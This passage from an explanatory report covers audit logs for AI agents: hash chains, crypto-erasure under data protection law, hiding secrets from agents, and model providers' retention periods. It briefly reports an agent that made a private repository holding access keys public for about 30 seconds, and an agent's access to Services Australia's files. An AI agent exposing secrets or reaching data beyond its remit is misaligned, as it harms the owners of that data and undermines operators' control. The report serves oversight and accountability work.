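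TRACE, another draft, resembles a manifest more closely. According to Kainan and Hershman, it ties a run to the model's identity, a measurement of the running software, the policy and a hash of the tool calls. It does not connect the run to the code change that the run produced. None of these drafts, as described by Zhao and by Kainan and Hershman, requires a person to approve each change to the scaffold.

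### Personal data and secrets

A permanent log can conflict with European data protection law, which lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it. The law also gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The shop could keep the disputed refund's details while the dispute lasted, even if the customer asked it to delete them. It would have much less reason to keep the account number from an undisputed 20-euro refund for ten years.

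The log should not contain passwords or access keys. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that lets the agent refer to a secret by name. The gateway inserts the real value only after it has authorised the call, so the secret does not appear in the agent's request. ASH replaces recognisable keys in a tool's output with a label before the model reads the output, and it rejects Git changes that contain such keys.

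Version histories need the same care. An agent in ASH once made public, for about 30 seconds, a private code repository whose old versions contained access keys. Deleting a key from the current file would have left it in those versions, so the only safe response to such a leak is to replace the key.

Erasing personal data from Git is also awkward. Each version's identifier depends on the versions before it, so removing a customer's name from an old version changes every later identifier. Manifests and approval records that use those identifiers would point to versions that no longer exist. The shop can avoid this by keeping customer data out of its rules and skills, and by storing the agent's memory outside Git.

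An operator also has to keep track of copies of the log and limit who can read it. PegasusAI Studio stores conversations, with consent, inside its own computing cluster and does not make them public. Entrabot reads its audit log to build a daily summary email. The email could help someone notice a problem quickly, but if it includes a customer's name, deleting the log entry would not remove that name from the recipient's inbox.

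### Erasing data without breaking the chain

If a hash chain covers the full text of each entry, deleting a customer's details breaks the chain. Cryptographic erasure avoids this. The operator usually encrypts each customer's data with a separate key and destroys that key when the data must be erased. Nobody can then read the encrypted text, even in old backups, as long as no copy of the key survives.

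The keys must be independent. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key would achieve little if the operator could derive it again from the batch key.

Kodathala uses the term "crypto-erasure" for a slightly different procedure. The aiAuthZ gateway encrypts messages, tool arguments and results under one master key. When the retention period ends, it clears these encrypted fields but keeps the rest of each row. It then marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The gateway cannot destroy the master key, because that would make every other customer's data unreadable.

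The chain still verifies because each row's hash covers a digest of the content, not the encrypted content itself. A digest is a hash of one piece of data. In simplified form:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), i, d_i, decision_i)

Here i is the entry's sequence number, d_i is the digest of its content, and decision_i records whether the gateway allowed the action. Clearing the content does not change these values.

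The toy hash function from earlier shows the effect. To keep the sums short, each hash here is (31 × previous hash + digest) mod 997, and the digests are invented.

| Refund | Digest | Hash | Hash after erasing the 480-euro refund's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 480 euros | 212 | 982 | 982 |
| 35 euros | 8 | 540 | 540 |

A checking program can recalculate the chain from the digests alone, so it gets 540 both before and after the erasure. As with any hash chain, the operator also needs an outside checkpoint, and aiAuthZ supplies its latest hash to use as one.

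The remaining digest can still reveal the deleted content. If the content was only an email address, anyone with a list of the shop's customers could hash each address and look for a match. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the content.

The same method cannot erase fields that the hash covers directly. The reasons for aiAuthZ's decisions can include details such as the path of a file the agent tried to open, and that path might contain a customer's name. If the chain covers such a field, the operator cannot clear it without causing a mismatch. A designer should therefore use arbitrary customer numbers instead of names in those fields and store the list that links numbers to names separately.

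Erasure also removes evidence that investigators may need. Once the shop has cleared the amount and recipient, investigators can tell from the log that the gateway allowed a refund, but not that the refund was 480 euros. The shop should therefore set a retention period that lasts as long as a customer could still bring a claim.

### What the model provider keeps

A shop that rents its model cannot rely on the provider to keep these records. Anthropic's retention periods depend on the service:

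| Data | How long Anthropic keeps them |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the standard Claude API | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Session transcripts in hosted Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes them |
| Session transcripts in self-hosted Managed Agents | The customer stores them |

Developers use the API to send requests directly to the model. Anthropic may keep API data for longer if it needs the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law, or if the customer uses a service that stores data longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets out the transcript rules. A company with an Enterprise plan can set its own retention period of 30 days or more for chats, but that setting doesn't apply to Managed Agents.

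According to Anthropic, even customers who have arranged for it to keep no data must allow retention if they want to use certain models. A company that promises its own customers that nobody stores their messages should check whether a new model requires retention before switching to it.

Memory may have a shorter history than the session log. *Claude Managed Agents*, an unofficial set of notes, reports that the platform saves a new version of memory after every change but keeps each version for only 30 days, except for the most recent ones. If that is correct, an investigator could read a three-month-old session but be unable to recover the memory the agent had when the session began.

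Thirty days is shorter than both the AI Act's six months and the 84 days between an OpenAI agent's access to Services Australia's files and the notice to the agency. A deployer that uses the standard API should therefore save the model's inputs and outputs as they arrive, along with the model identifier from each response. It also needs its own copies of the tool results, approvals and memory, because the provider may never have received some of them.

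The shop should keep old versions of its rules and skills for at least as long as it keeps any log that refers to them. A refund skill should contain no customer data, so the shop has little reason under data protection law to delete it early.
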